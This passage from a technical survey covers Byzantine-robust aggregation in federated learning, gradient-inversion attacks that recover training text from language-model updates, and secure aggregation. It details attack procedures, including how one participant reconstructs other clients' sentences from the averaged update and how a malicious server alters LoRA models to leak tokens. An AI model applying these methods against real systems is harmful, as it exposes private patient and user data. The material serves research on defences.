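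*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes participant momentum as the leading approach to Byzantine robustness, but warns about attackers who change over time. After a participant stops misbehaving, its earlier updates still affect $m_i$. With β = 0.9, the old value keeps 35% of its weight after ten honest rounds. If a different set of participants is malicious in every round, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every method. Momentum also helps little on a phone that takes part only once, and it does not reduce lasting differences between participants' data, so the κG² term remains.

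### What a wrong guess of f costs

The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all need a value for f, which the organiser has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the guess, f̂, is wrong.

Underestimating the number of attackers can make training diverge. If three attackers send enormous values and the trimmed mean removes only two values from each end, one of the enormous values stays in the average.

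If the guess is too high, training still converges to within some error, but the best possible κ is of order

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

which grows with f̂. The argument with zeros and ones explains this too. A rule that must withstand f̂ attackers has to return 0 whenever n − f̂ participants send 0, even if all f̂ participants who sent 1 are honest. With 16 participants and no attackers, guessing f̂ = 7 gives 7/9, whereas guessing correctly gives 0. The remaining error is this fraction times G², up to a constant, so overestimating costs most when data differ.

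Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants and the trimmed mean. Attackers sent random noise. These are some of the accuracies:

| Guess f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
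| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Assuming three attackers when there were four lowered accuracy by 50 points with similar data. Assuming seven when there were none lowered it by about 2 points with similar data and 22 with very different data. An organiser can therefore overestimate the number of attackers with little loss of accuracy if participants hold similar data, but not if their data differ greatly. With very different data and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because trimming mostly removed the attackers' extreme values when there were some, and honest values when there were none.

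Yang and Imam try to estimate f from the updates. For each update, their method sorts the distances to all the others, removes extreme ones and looks for the point where the rest split most clearly into a near and a far group. With 48 of 100 participants malicious, it did about as well as Krum and Multi-Krum in most cases. The attackers sent random noise of two strengths or trained on flipped labels. None tried to stay close to the honest updates, as the attack in A Little Is Enough does, and such an attack may leave no gap between the two groups.

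### Matching the rule to the system

A low κ does not guarantee good results against every attack. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with 4 of 17 participants malicious and very uneven data. The geometric median reached 92% accuracy against the A Little Is Enough attack but 58% against sign flipping. The trimmed mean reached 76% and 27%, and Krum 10% and 51%. González and colleagues therefore rank rules by their accuracy under the most damaging attack tested. The geometric median ranks first by that measure across the five attacks in the digit experiment, although the trimmed mean has the better guarantee. Mixing each update with its neighbours before combining them, a remedy for differing data, raised the worst result of each of these rules to at least 70%.

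Small groups cannot use some rules. Four hospitals that allow for one bad member cannot use the original Krum, which needs five participants, or Bulyan, which needs seven. For them, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, because both average the two middle values.

The table below applies to attacks on overall accuracy, since a backdoor can pass most of these rules. It omits eigenvalue-based rules, which check for directions in which updates vary suspiciously and are useful mainly when privacy noise is added. If the same participants return every round, participant momentum is worth adding to any rule in the table.

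| Rule | Attackers tolerated | Server's work | Settings | Sensible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | A very small share | dn | Length limit | Thousands of phones join each round and attackers are well below 1% |
| Median | f < n/2 | dn | None | f is unknown, and gradients are not strongly skewed |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | dn log n | f | A contract or identity check gives a reliable limit on f |
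| Geometric median | f < n/2 | dn per pass | Number of passes | f is unknown and several kinds of attack are plausible |
| Krum | f < (n − 2)/2 | dn² | f | Rarely; Multi-Krum uses more of the honest work |
| Multi-Krum | f < (n − 2)/2, or n/2 with the extra neighbour | dn² | f and m | A few dozen participants hold similar data, and faults spoil whole updates |
| Bulyan | f ≤ (n − 3)/4 | dn² | f | Attackers may hide a large change in a few parameters, and some loss of accuracy is acceptable |
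| Centred clipping | 10% proven, more in tests | dn per pass | Clipping radius | The same participants return each round and use momentum |

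## Combining updates when participants' data differ

A robust rule reduces the influence of updates that differ from the rest. When participants hold similar data, honest updates differ only because of noise, which larger batches and momentum reduce. When their data differ, honest updates differ even if participants compute their gradients exactly. For example, if one of ten participating hospitals is a children's hospital, it sends an unusual update every round, and the server cannot tell from the update alone whether the hospital has unusual data or is attacking.

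Differences in participants' data can make robust aggregation rules inaccurate even without an attacker. Suppose 11 of 21 honest participants send −1 and the other ten send 1. The mean is about −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest participants who held different digits, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. Larger batches do not help, because more examples from one participant do not make its data more like the others'.

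### A limit that no rule can beat

Suppose ten participants train one parameter w, and each has the loss ½(w − w*)² with its own optimum w*. Eight report an optimum of 0 and two report 5. Up to two of the ten may be malicious.

- If the two at 5 are lying, the honest participants are the eight at 0, and the right answer is 0.
- If two of those at 0 are lying, the honest participants are six at 0 and two at 5, and the right answer is 10/8 = 1.25.

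The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. However long training runs, that answer is off by at least 0.625 in one of the cases. The median and the trimmed mean both return 0, which is off by 1.25 in the second case, twice the unavoidable error.

*Robust Distributed Learning* proves a general version of this limit. If the honest loss has curvature of at least μ, no algorithm can guarantee to bring it closer to its minimum than

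$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

When there are few attackers and B is small, the bound is of order (f/n)G². In the second case of the example, μ = 1, B = 0, and G² is the variance of the honest gradients, 4.6875. The bound is then 0.195, which is exactly the excess loss ½ · 0.625² at the best compromise.

The term B matters because a bound with G alone requires honest gradients to stay within a fixed distance of each other for every possible model. This condition fails even in simple regression. If one participant has the loss ½w² and another has data whose loss does not depend on w, their gradients are w and 0, and the gap between them grows without limit as |w| increases.

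Participants with no data relevant to a parameter also make that parameter easier to attack. Suppose three of nine participants have no relevant data and send a gradient of 0. Three others have their optimum at 0, and the last three have theirs at 1,000. With f = 3, either of the last two groups may be malicious, so the right answer is either 0 or 1,000, and any estimate is off by at least 500 in one of the two cases. Attackers can make this error arbitrarily large by choosing a more distant value, so a third of the participants is enough to remove any guarantee, instead of the usual half.

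This is an instance of the breakdown point 1/(2 + B²). Half of the honest participants send a gradient g and half send 0, so the variance equals the square of the mean, which gives B² = 1 and a breakdown point of one third. More generally, if n − 2f participants have no relevant data, B² is (n − 2f)/f, which rearranges to f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

In an experiment in the same paper, each of ten honest participants held images of a single digit, and attackers reversed the signs of their gradients. The four robust rules tested all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of participants.

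Training can avoid this limit if the model is flexible enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, because all honest gradients then vanish at the same point and G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided B² is small enough for the share of attackers. Honest participants' updates become more alike as training proceeds, so attackers find it harder to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues expect models to be flexible enough in most realistic settings, but no model can fit both datasets if two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently.

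### Mixing updates before combining them

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the inputs to a robust rule more alike:

1. Shuffle the updates at random.
2. Divide them into buckets of s updates, usually two, and average each bucket.
3. Apply a robust rule to the averages.

When the 21 participants who send 1 or −1 are grouped into buckets of two, about half the buckets contain one of each value and average to 0. The median of the bucket averages is then almost always 0, close to the true mean of −0.05. Using buckets of s updates divides the variance between honest inputs by s, but one malicious update corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so bucketing can also multiply the malicious share by s.

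Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect of buckets of two on digit classifiers trained by participants who held different digits. The last two columns are for the mimic attack, in which attackers copy an honest participant.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
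| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, avoids the random shuffle:

1. For each update, find the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. Replace the update with their average.
3. Apply a robust rule to the n averages.

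With the same 21 participants and f = 4, each update is replaced by the average of the 17 updates closest to it, including itself. For participants who sent 1, this averages ten updates of 1 and seven of −1, giving 0.18. For those who sent −1, the average is −0.29. The median is now −0.29 instead of −1. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of dn² operations, about as many as Krum.

If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, which bounds its squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates, mixing brings the coefficient to at most

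$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

This matters most for Krum and the two medians, whose proven coefficients do not shrink as attackers become rarer. With 10 attackers among 1,000 participants, the limit for Krum falls from 5.9 to 0.56, and the remaining error has the best possible order, (f/n)G². With 10 attackers among 100 participants, the formula gives 6.7, no better than the 6.6 for Krum alone. The measured gains are much larger than those calculated here.

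The table shows each method's accuracy under the most damaging of the five attacks in Allouah and colleagues' digit experiment, where 4 of the 17 participants were malicious. Averaging reached 98% accuracy when there were no attackers.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
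| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing made the geometric median's worst result worse. With buckets of two, 4 attackers among 17 participants can corrupt 4 of the 9 buckets, which is close to half. The trimmed mean must then drop four values from each end, which leaves only the middle one, so it scores the same as the median. Bucketing is a reasonable choice when attackers are rare, but mixing is safer when they may be a fifth of the participants or more.

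But mixing cannot overcome the general limit. In the example with optima at 0 and 5, it changes each of the two fives to 1.25 and leaves the eight zeros unchanged, so the median is still 0.

### When the plain average does better

For the same ten participants, the plain average is 1. Its error is 1 if the two participants at 5 are the attackers and 0.25 if two of the others are. Its worst error is therefore smaller than the median's 1.25, as long as the attackers cannot send values more extreme than 5.

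Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their attackers change labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. Let δ be the malicious share, A the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest gradient. Up to constants, the squared gradient that remains after long training is

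- δ²A² for the plain average,
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean,
- δξ² for centred clipping.

No method that ignores participants' identities can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ², where δ is the share of attackers and ξ measures how much honest participants' data differ. When ξ is about as large as A, the plain average achieves this order for any share of attackers, while the trimmed mean's guarantee breaks down as δ approaches one half.

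This does not contradict the worst-case theory, which puts no limit on A. If the two attackers in the example sent 1,000 instead of 5, the average would be 200 and the median would still be 0. False labels cannot make updates arbitrarily large in this way. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues proved that the size of the inputs limits the gradient whatever the labels are. In their experiments with neural networks, A also stayed bounded.

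In tests of the rules, one of ten participants flipped its labels. When participants had similar data, the plain average was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression. When each participant held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate, and the trimmed mean failed altogether on neural networks. In this single-class setting, however, only the poisoned participant had examples of its class, so no rule could have learned that class properly. In a further test on digits, with data split in varying proportions, the plain average was the most accurate mainly where the split was most uneven.

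An organiser can rely on this result only if attackers cannot alter the training program. If they might be able to, capping the length of updates before averaging also limits how far a false update can be from the honest ones.

### Judging updates with trusted data

The ten-participant example has no solution because the server has only the updates. A small trusted dataset can resolve the ambiguity. If the best value for that dataset is near 1.25, the two participants at 5 are probably honest.

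*Zeno* (2018) scores each gradient based on how a step along it would change the loss on a sample of data at the server, and gives preference to gradients with high scores. *FLTrust* (2020) gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's own update, and adjusts their lengths. Neither method needs an honest majority, because both compare updates with the server's trusted data rather than with each other.

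Bant, a method from Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, adds a memory. Let $F_S$ be the loss on the trusted data. In each round, the server works out how much participant i's gradient alone would reduce that loss:

$$c_i=F_S(w_t)-F_S(w_t-\eta g_i).$$

It then updates the participant's weight,

$$a_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,a_i+\beta\,\frac{\max(c_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(c_j,0)},$$

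and takes a step with the weighted gradients, leaving out any whose $c_i$ is not positive. The memory helps because an honest gradient from a small batch sometimes raises the loss by chance. The convergence proof requires only one honest participant.

MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) reports tests of Bant on detecting abnormal heart recordings. Scores are G-means, which combine accuracy on normal and abnormal recordings and equal 1 for a perfect detector. When 60% of participants flipped labels, Bant scored 0.956, the ordinary optimiser Adam 0.262 and Zeno 0.014. A variant called SimBant compares each participant's predictions on the trusted data with the server's. When 80% of participants sent the honest average with its sign reversed, SimBant scored 0.955 and most competitors scored below 0.20.

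These methods rely on the trusted data to represent all participants. If the trusted data in the example are best fit by 0, then once the model reaches 0, every step towards 5 raises the loss on the trusted data. The two participants at 5 lose all influence, whether or not they are honest. The error guarantee for Bant contains one term for the difference between participants' data and another that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trusted examples. The first term remains even when nobody attacks, whereas the corresponding error of a good robust rule shrinks with f/n.

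Molodtsov and colleagues object that earlier methods for differing data required the server to hold a representative sample from all participants, which defeats the purpose of leaving the data with the participants. In their own analysis, the server acts as one of the participants and uses its own data, and the others' data are assumed to be similar enough.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method. The server measures the loss of every submitted model on the trusted data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. This works even if only one participant besides the server is honest, but it assumes that honest participants have similar data. Here too, an honest participant with unusual data would probably be excluded, because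 its model would have a high loss. Even when nobody is malicious, the split would discard some honest models in every round unless all the losses were equal.

### Learning how much each participant should count

Most robust methods give equal weight to every update that survives filtering. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that this can leave some labels underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, trains the weights $a_i$ together with the model:

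$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iF_i(w),$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, no weight exceeds a set maximum, and at most s of them differ from zero. With s = n − f, the server excludes at least f participants.

Each training step takes two exchanges. Participants first send their gradients at the current model, and the server combines these using the old participant weights to compute a tentative new model. Participants then return their losses and gradients at that model. The server raises a participant's weight if its first gradient points the same way as the combined new gradient, and lowers the weight in proportion to the loss the participant reports. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the constraints and uses them to update the model.

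In tests with 200 participants and up to 40% attackers, FedLAW usually did better than the other defences. On CIFAR-10 with moderately different data, when 40% of participants flipped labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. Bulyan's guarantee only holds when fewer than 25% of participants are attackers. When 40% reversed their gradients and data differed more, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

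The main guarantee assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximate this condition by shortening long gradients. The method also changes the goal of training, because it gives less weight to participants with high losses. An honest participant with difficult data may therefore have less influence on the model, and its loss may then stay high.

### What filtering does to minorities

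Suppose all ten participants in the example are honest. The average, 1, gives each of the two participants at 5 a loss of 8 and each of the others a loss of 0.5. The median, 0, raises the loss to 12.5 for each of the two and lowers it to zero for the others. A report of overall accuracy could easily hide the minority's higher loss.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives and calls the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods can exclude honest participants with statistically rare data, especially those from minority groups.

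The conflict is sharpest when training deliberately favours participants whom the model serves badly. In q-fair learning, each participant multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, so those with the highest losses tend to send the longest updates. A filter that rejects long updates can therefore remove the participants the method is meant to help. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter cannot use length alone to distinguish an honest participant with a high loss from an attacker who has scaled up a false update.

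In a method called FUSE, the server uses 20 trusted examples of each class to compute a reference update for that class. It then approximates each participant's update as a sum of the reference updates with non-negative weights. It first rejects updates whose weights add up to far more than usual, then those that the sum approximates worst. An honest participant who holds only a rare class still fits, because its update resembles the reference update for that class. In the paper that proposed it, FUSE rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest updates with high losses.

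Sun and colleagues sampled ten honest participants per round and added four attackers. On CIFAR-10, FUSE kept 73.9% accuracy under the worst of seven attacks, and 63.6% for the tenth of participants with the lowest accuracy. The corresponding figures for FLTrust were 43.8% and 30.5%. The guarantees for FUSE cover participants who hold the same classes in different proportions, but not those whose data look different within each class, such as a hospital whose scanner produces images unlike those from other hospitals.

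Attackers can also target fairness by making the model worse for one group while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Fairis* (2026) argues that distance-based rules miss such attacks because the false updates lie within the normal range of honest ones. It therefore weights updates by a fairness score, which requires a way to measure how the model treats each group.

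## What updates reveal about private data

A server that compares individual updates to filter out attackers can also try to reconstruct participants' private data from those updates (gradient inversion). A curious server sees each participant's update, while a curious participant sees only the successive shared models, which reveal the average update. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more about the data.

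### Recovering a record by division

A linear layer, the basic building block of neural networks, multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b. Output j is

$$y_j=\sum_k W_{jk}x_k+b_j.$$

Let $\delta_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $y_j$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}}=\delta_j x_k,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j}=\delta_j.$$

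Dividing row j of the weight gradient by the matching bias gradient therefore returns x exactly, as long as $\delta_j$ is not zero.

Suppose a hospital computes a gradient from one patient, aged 70 with 3 earlier admissions, and the slope is 0.1. The hospital sends weight gradients of 7 and 0.3 and a bias gradient of 0.1. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 70 and 3, the patient's age and number of earlier admissions.

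If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 40 with 1 earlier admission, whose slope is 0.3, the gradients add up to 19, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the first two by the third gives 47.5 and 1.5, a weighted average that matches neither patient. But many networks switch an output off for some inputs, and those inputs contribute nothing to that output's gradients. If only one patient in the batch switches an output on, dividing that output's gradients still returns that patient's record.

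### Searching for data that match the gradient

When division fails, the attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker knows the model, so they can compute the gradient that any guess x′ would produce. They start from random data and keep adjusting x′ to reduce

$$D\bigl(\nabla\ell(w;x'),\,g\bigr),$$

where g is the observed gradient and D measures the difference between the two. Geiping and colleagues improved the matching in 2020, and the method became effective on images.

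Larger batches make the search harder because the number of unknowns grows while the length of the gradient stays the same. Different batches can then produce similar gradients, and the search can get stuck on a wrong answer. Text is even harder to recover than images because a small error in a vector may turn it into a different word, while an image with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable.

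Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, compared attacks by a curious server on BERT, a small language model, using short English sentences. These are their scores for word overlap between the recovered and the true text:

| Attack | 1 sentence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019) | 58.6% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 16.1% |
| LAMP (2022), which also favours fluent text | 83.9% | 56.4% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
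| DAGER (2024) | 99.6% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 63.6% |
| FedSpy-LLM (2026) | 94.5% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 79.8% |

The 2019 attack recovered little of the word order. Even with a single sentence, its score for pairs of adjacent words was only 7.6%.

### Testing which words fit the gradient

DAGER, by Petrov and colleagues, replaces the search with a test of each word in the vocabulary. A language model represents every token by a vector called an embedding. The length of this vector is the model's hidden dimension, for example 768 in a small model and 4,096 in a larger one. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of all tokens in the batch. If a layer computes Q = ZW, then

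$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=Z^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q}.$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings. If the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, the columns usually span the same space as the embeddings. The server can therefore check whether a token's embedding lies in that span, and if it does, the token was probably in the batch. Similar tests on the next layer help put the tokens in order.

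Suppose the hidden dimension is 3 and the batch contains two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals the sum of the first two, so a token with embedding (1, 1, 0) fails the test. If the batch also contains a token with embedding (1, 0, 0), weighted sums of the three embeddings can produce any three-dimensional vector, so every token in the vocabulary passes.

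The test therefore becomes useless once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension. If the hidden dimension is 768, a batch of 48 sentences of 16 tokens each reaches that limit. In Meerza and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 with film reviews, DAGER's word overlap was 75.3% for batches of 32 and zero for batches of 64.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. It recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

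### How one participant can read the others' sentences

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences from the average update alone. The attacker receives the models $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$, computes the average gradient from their difference and removes their own contribution:

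$$\bar g=\frac{w_t-w_{t+1}}{\eta},\qquad R=\frac{n\bar g-g_{\text{own}}}{n-1}.$$

R is the average gradient of the other n − 1 participants. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. **Find the tokens.** The model stores one row of parameters for each token's embedding. In many models, only the rows of tokens that occur in the data have a non-zero gradient. In one test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, this revealed 866 of 921 tokens with no false ones. GPT-2 uses the same rows for input and output, which gives nearly every row a gradient, so the attacker found 875 of 906 tokens in a list of 4,096 candidates.
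2. **Propose sentences.** Starting from each token, the attacker builds sentences one token at a time and keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step. In the output layer, the gradient row for a token includes the model's internal states for the text that preceded it. The attacker runs the model on a candidate beginning and checks whether the resulting state points in a similar direction to the row for a possible next token. Fluent continuations get a small bonus.
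3. **Verify them.** The attacker computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and compares it with R, token by token, at two places in the network. If the sentence was in the data, a token that occurs only there should match at both places after scaling by the same factor. A common word like "the" mixes contributions from many sentences and often fails to match. The attacker accepts a sentence if at least three tokens match with similar factors and one of them is near the end, which rules out mere beginnings.
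4. **Subtract them.** The attacker subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients from R. Some words now occur in only one remaining sentence, so more candidates can pass the next round of checks.

The attack stops when a pass yields no new sentences. In the main test, four other participants each had 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49. Every accepted sentence was correct. Without the comparison of internal states in step 2, the attack recovered nothing.

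This attack can exceed DAGER's limit because of the architecture of Pythia and GPT-J, the main models tested. Their first block contains a wide layer whose activations for each token depend only on that token. The attacker can therefore compute these activations in advance, which turns the layer's gradient into a set of linear equations with one unknown vector per distinct token. The equations can have a unique solution only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the layer's width, which is larger than the hidden dimension. A repeated token counts only once towards this limit, but repetition makes sentences harder to separate.

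Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly, with 100% precision, from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. DAGER and two other attacks recovered no exact sentences in any setting, even when there were fewer tokens than the hidden dimension. This comparison somewhat understates DAGER's performance, because DAGER cannot recover the final token of a sentence and so scores zero even when it gets every other token right.

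The attack does not always reach 100% precision. Precision was 80% when emails were cut off at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96 tokens. A reduced version of the attack on GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct. Success also falls as the total amount of text grows. With 512 snippets of up to eight tokens, the attack recovered 41% to 43%, whether the snippets came from many participants or a few.

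The attack assumes that participants train all the model's parameters and that the server takes a plain average of their raw gradients. It would probably work on four hospitals that each contribute 32 short notes per round. A thousand phones with ten 16-token messages each would contribute 160,000 tokens, about 200 times a hidden dimension of 768 and far beyond the range where the attack worked. Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only the average.

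### When participants train only small adapters

Participants often train only a small add-on to a large language model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. The width of these matrices, called the rank r, is usually between 1 and 64. Other adapters are small trainable layers that compress each token's vector and then expand it.

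Smaller updates leak less. With LoRA, the rank rather than the hidden dimension limits how many tokens DAGER can recover, so even at rank 64 it can handle only four sentences of 16 tokens. Meerza and colleagues attacked Llama-2 7B with four sentences per batch. The word overlap between the recovered and original text was 96.6% when participants trained all parameters, 55.7% with a variant of LoRA and 41.1% with adapters.

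In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered training text from models with an adapter directly after the embeddings. Dividing this adapter's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives mixtures of the tokens' embeddings. The server tests which tokens have embeddings in the span of these mixtures, then uses a second adapter to check possible sentences. On Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered text had 100% word overlap with the original for batches of 128.

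The width of the adapter's narrowest layer limits how many distinct tokens the attack can recover. In the main tests this width was half the hidden dimension, which probably explains part of the difference from Meerza and colleagues' results. Narrower adapters leaked less. On GPT-2 Large, overlap on film reviews fell from 100% for batches of 32 to zero for batches of 64. The attack does not apply directly to LoRA.

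*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) combines gradient inversion with an image generator to attack vision models trained with LoRA. The generator keeps the reconstructed images realistic, but it can also add false details that look plausible, so a sharp image may be inaccurate.

### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can design the model so that its updates leak private data. In earlier attacks, the server chose weights and biases so that no two tokens switched on the same outputs, and could then recover each token by division. LoRA matrices usually have no activation function after them to switch outputs on or off, so *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) uses a different design.

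The server first alters the frozen model so that each position in the text adds large values to its own part of the token's vector. It then sets the LoRA matrices so that each column of one gradient is a weighted average of all the token vectors, dominated by the token at one chosen position. Each column therefore reveals one token, so LoRA matrices of rank r reveal r tokens per block. The server can target different positions in different blocks, so with rank 16 and 11 usable blocks, it could target 176 tokens. The attack works on text and images, and unlike DAGER it can recover more tokens than the rank.

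The altered model may perform badly, but Sami and colleagues argue that users rarely verify a model they download or watch the loss while their device trains overnight. Participants can compare the frozen weights with a trusted public copy, if one exists. The LoRA matrices are harder to check because they are supposed to change every round.

### Checking whether a record was used

Membership inference is narrower and tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, since belonging to a cancer dataset reveals a diagnosis. Unlike in gradient inversion, the attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it. One approach checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low, ideally compared with models trained without it, because some records are easy for any model. An attacker who sees updates can also check whether the record's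 gradient fits them, as Shrikanth and colleagues do to verify sentences. The loss test needs only the finished model, so hiding the updates does not stop it.

### Conditions that protect less than they seem to

An attack can fail because the information is gone or because the method is fragile. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) shows the difference. DAGER accepts or rejects each token by a strict threshold, so small errors in the gradient can make it reject every correct token. TIGER instead adjusts a guessed embedding until it lies as close as possible to the span of the gradient.

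With gradients rounded to 16 bits, DAGER recovered nothing, while TIGER's word overlap on four 16-token sequences fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to every gradient entry, TIGER reached 71.1% overlap for a single sequence but only 19.4% for eight. Noise up to ten times stronger had little effect on the model's own accuracy. TIGER still works only when the number of tokens is smaller than the model's hidden dimension.

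| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Light noise | Stopped the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues at every level they tested |
| Clipping long updates | No effect on that attack; cut word overlap for Meerza and colleagues from 77.2% to 62.9% |
| Several local steps | No effect on the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues in 20 configurations |
| Adam-style steps at the server | Stopped that attack in the first round, where the step shows little more than the signs of the gradient |
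| Dropping the smallest entries of an update | Chen and colleagues still reached 60% to 65% overlap after 90% of entries were dropped, about 25% after 99% and under 5% after 99.9% |

Shrikanth and colleagues also rely on tight tolerances to verify sentences, so a more tolerant version of their attack might survive some noise. They caution that an attacker who accounts for the server's optimiser might get around the Adam-style steps too. Results for the same attack can conflict. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise of 0.00001 reduced DAGER's score to zero on one model, while Meerza and colleagues measured 70.9% at the same noise level on another model, higher than the 63.6% they reported without noise.

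Chen and colleagues reduced word overlap to below 2% with much stronger noise, but the model became unusable. Their server added the noise after collecting the updates, so the noise would not protect participants from the server itself.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, note that attackers can also work around frozen embeddings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Before training, their own defence replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, chosen to keep the model's internal states close to the original ones. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the trained models performed about as well as those trained on the original text. The defence remained highly effective in tests against attackers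 who knew the method and its settings. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and the defence does not give the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy provides.

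## Hiding individual updates while checking that they are valid

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, which is all that plain averaging requires. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol designed for phones, and much later work builds on it.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

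Participants first round their updates to whole numbers and agree to calculate modulo a number R larger than any possible sum. With R = 100, numbers wrap round after 99, so −3 becomes 97. Each pair of participants then agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and −3. A and B agree on 42, A and C on 77, and B and C on 19.

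| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +42 + 77 | 24 |
| B | 8 | −42 + 19 | 85 |
| C | −3 | −77 − 19 | 1 |

The three numbers add up to 110, or 10 modulo 100, which is the sum of the updates. The server can't learn anything about A's update from 24 alone, because every possible update would produce 24 with some choice of masks.

A model with d parameters needs d masks for each pair. To avoid exchanging them all, each pair agrees on a short secret seed and expands it into d random-looking numbers. The pair derives the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which creates a shared secret from public messages.

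With 1,024 participants, about a million parameters and 16-bit entries, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. Most of the increase comes from the wrap-around arithmetic, which uses 26 bits per entry so that it can hold the sum of 1,024 entries. The server's computation can grow with dn², since it may have to recompute many masks when participants drop out.

### When participants drop out

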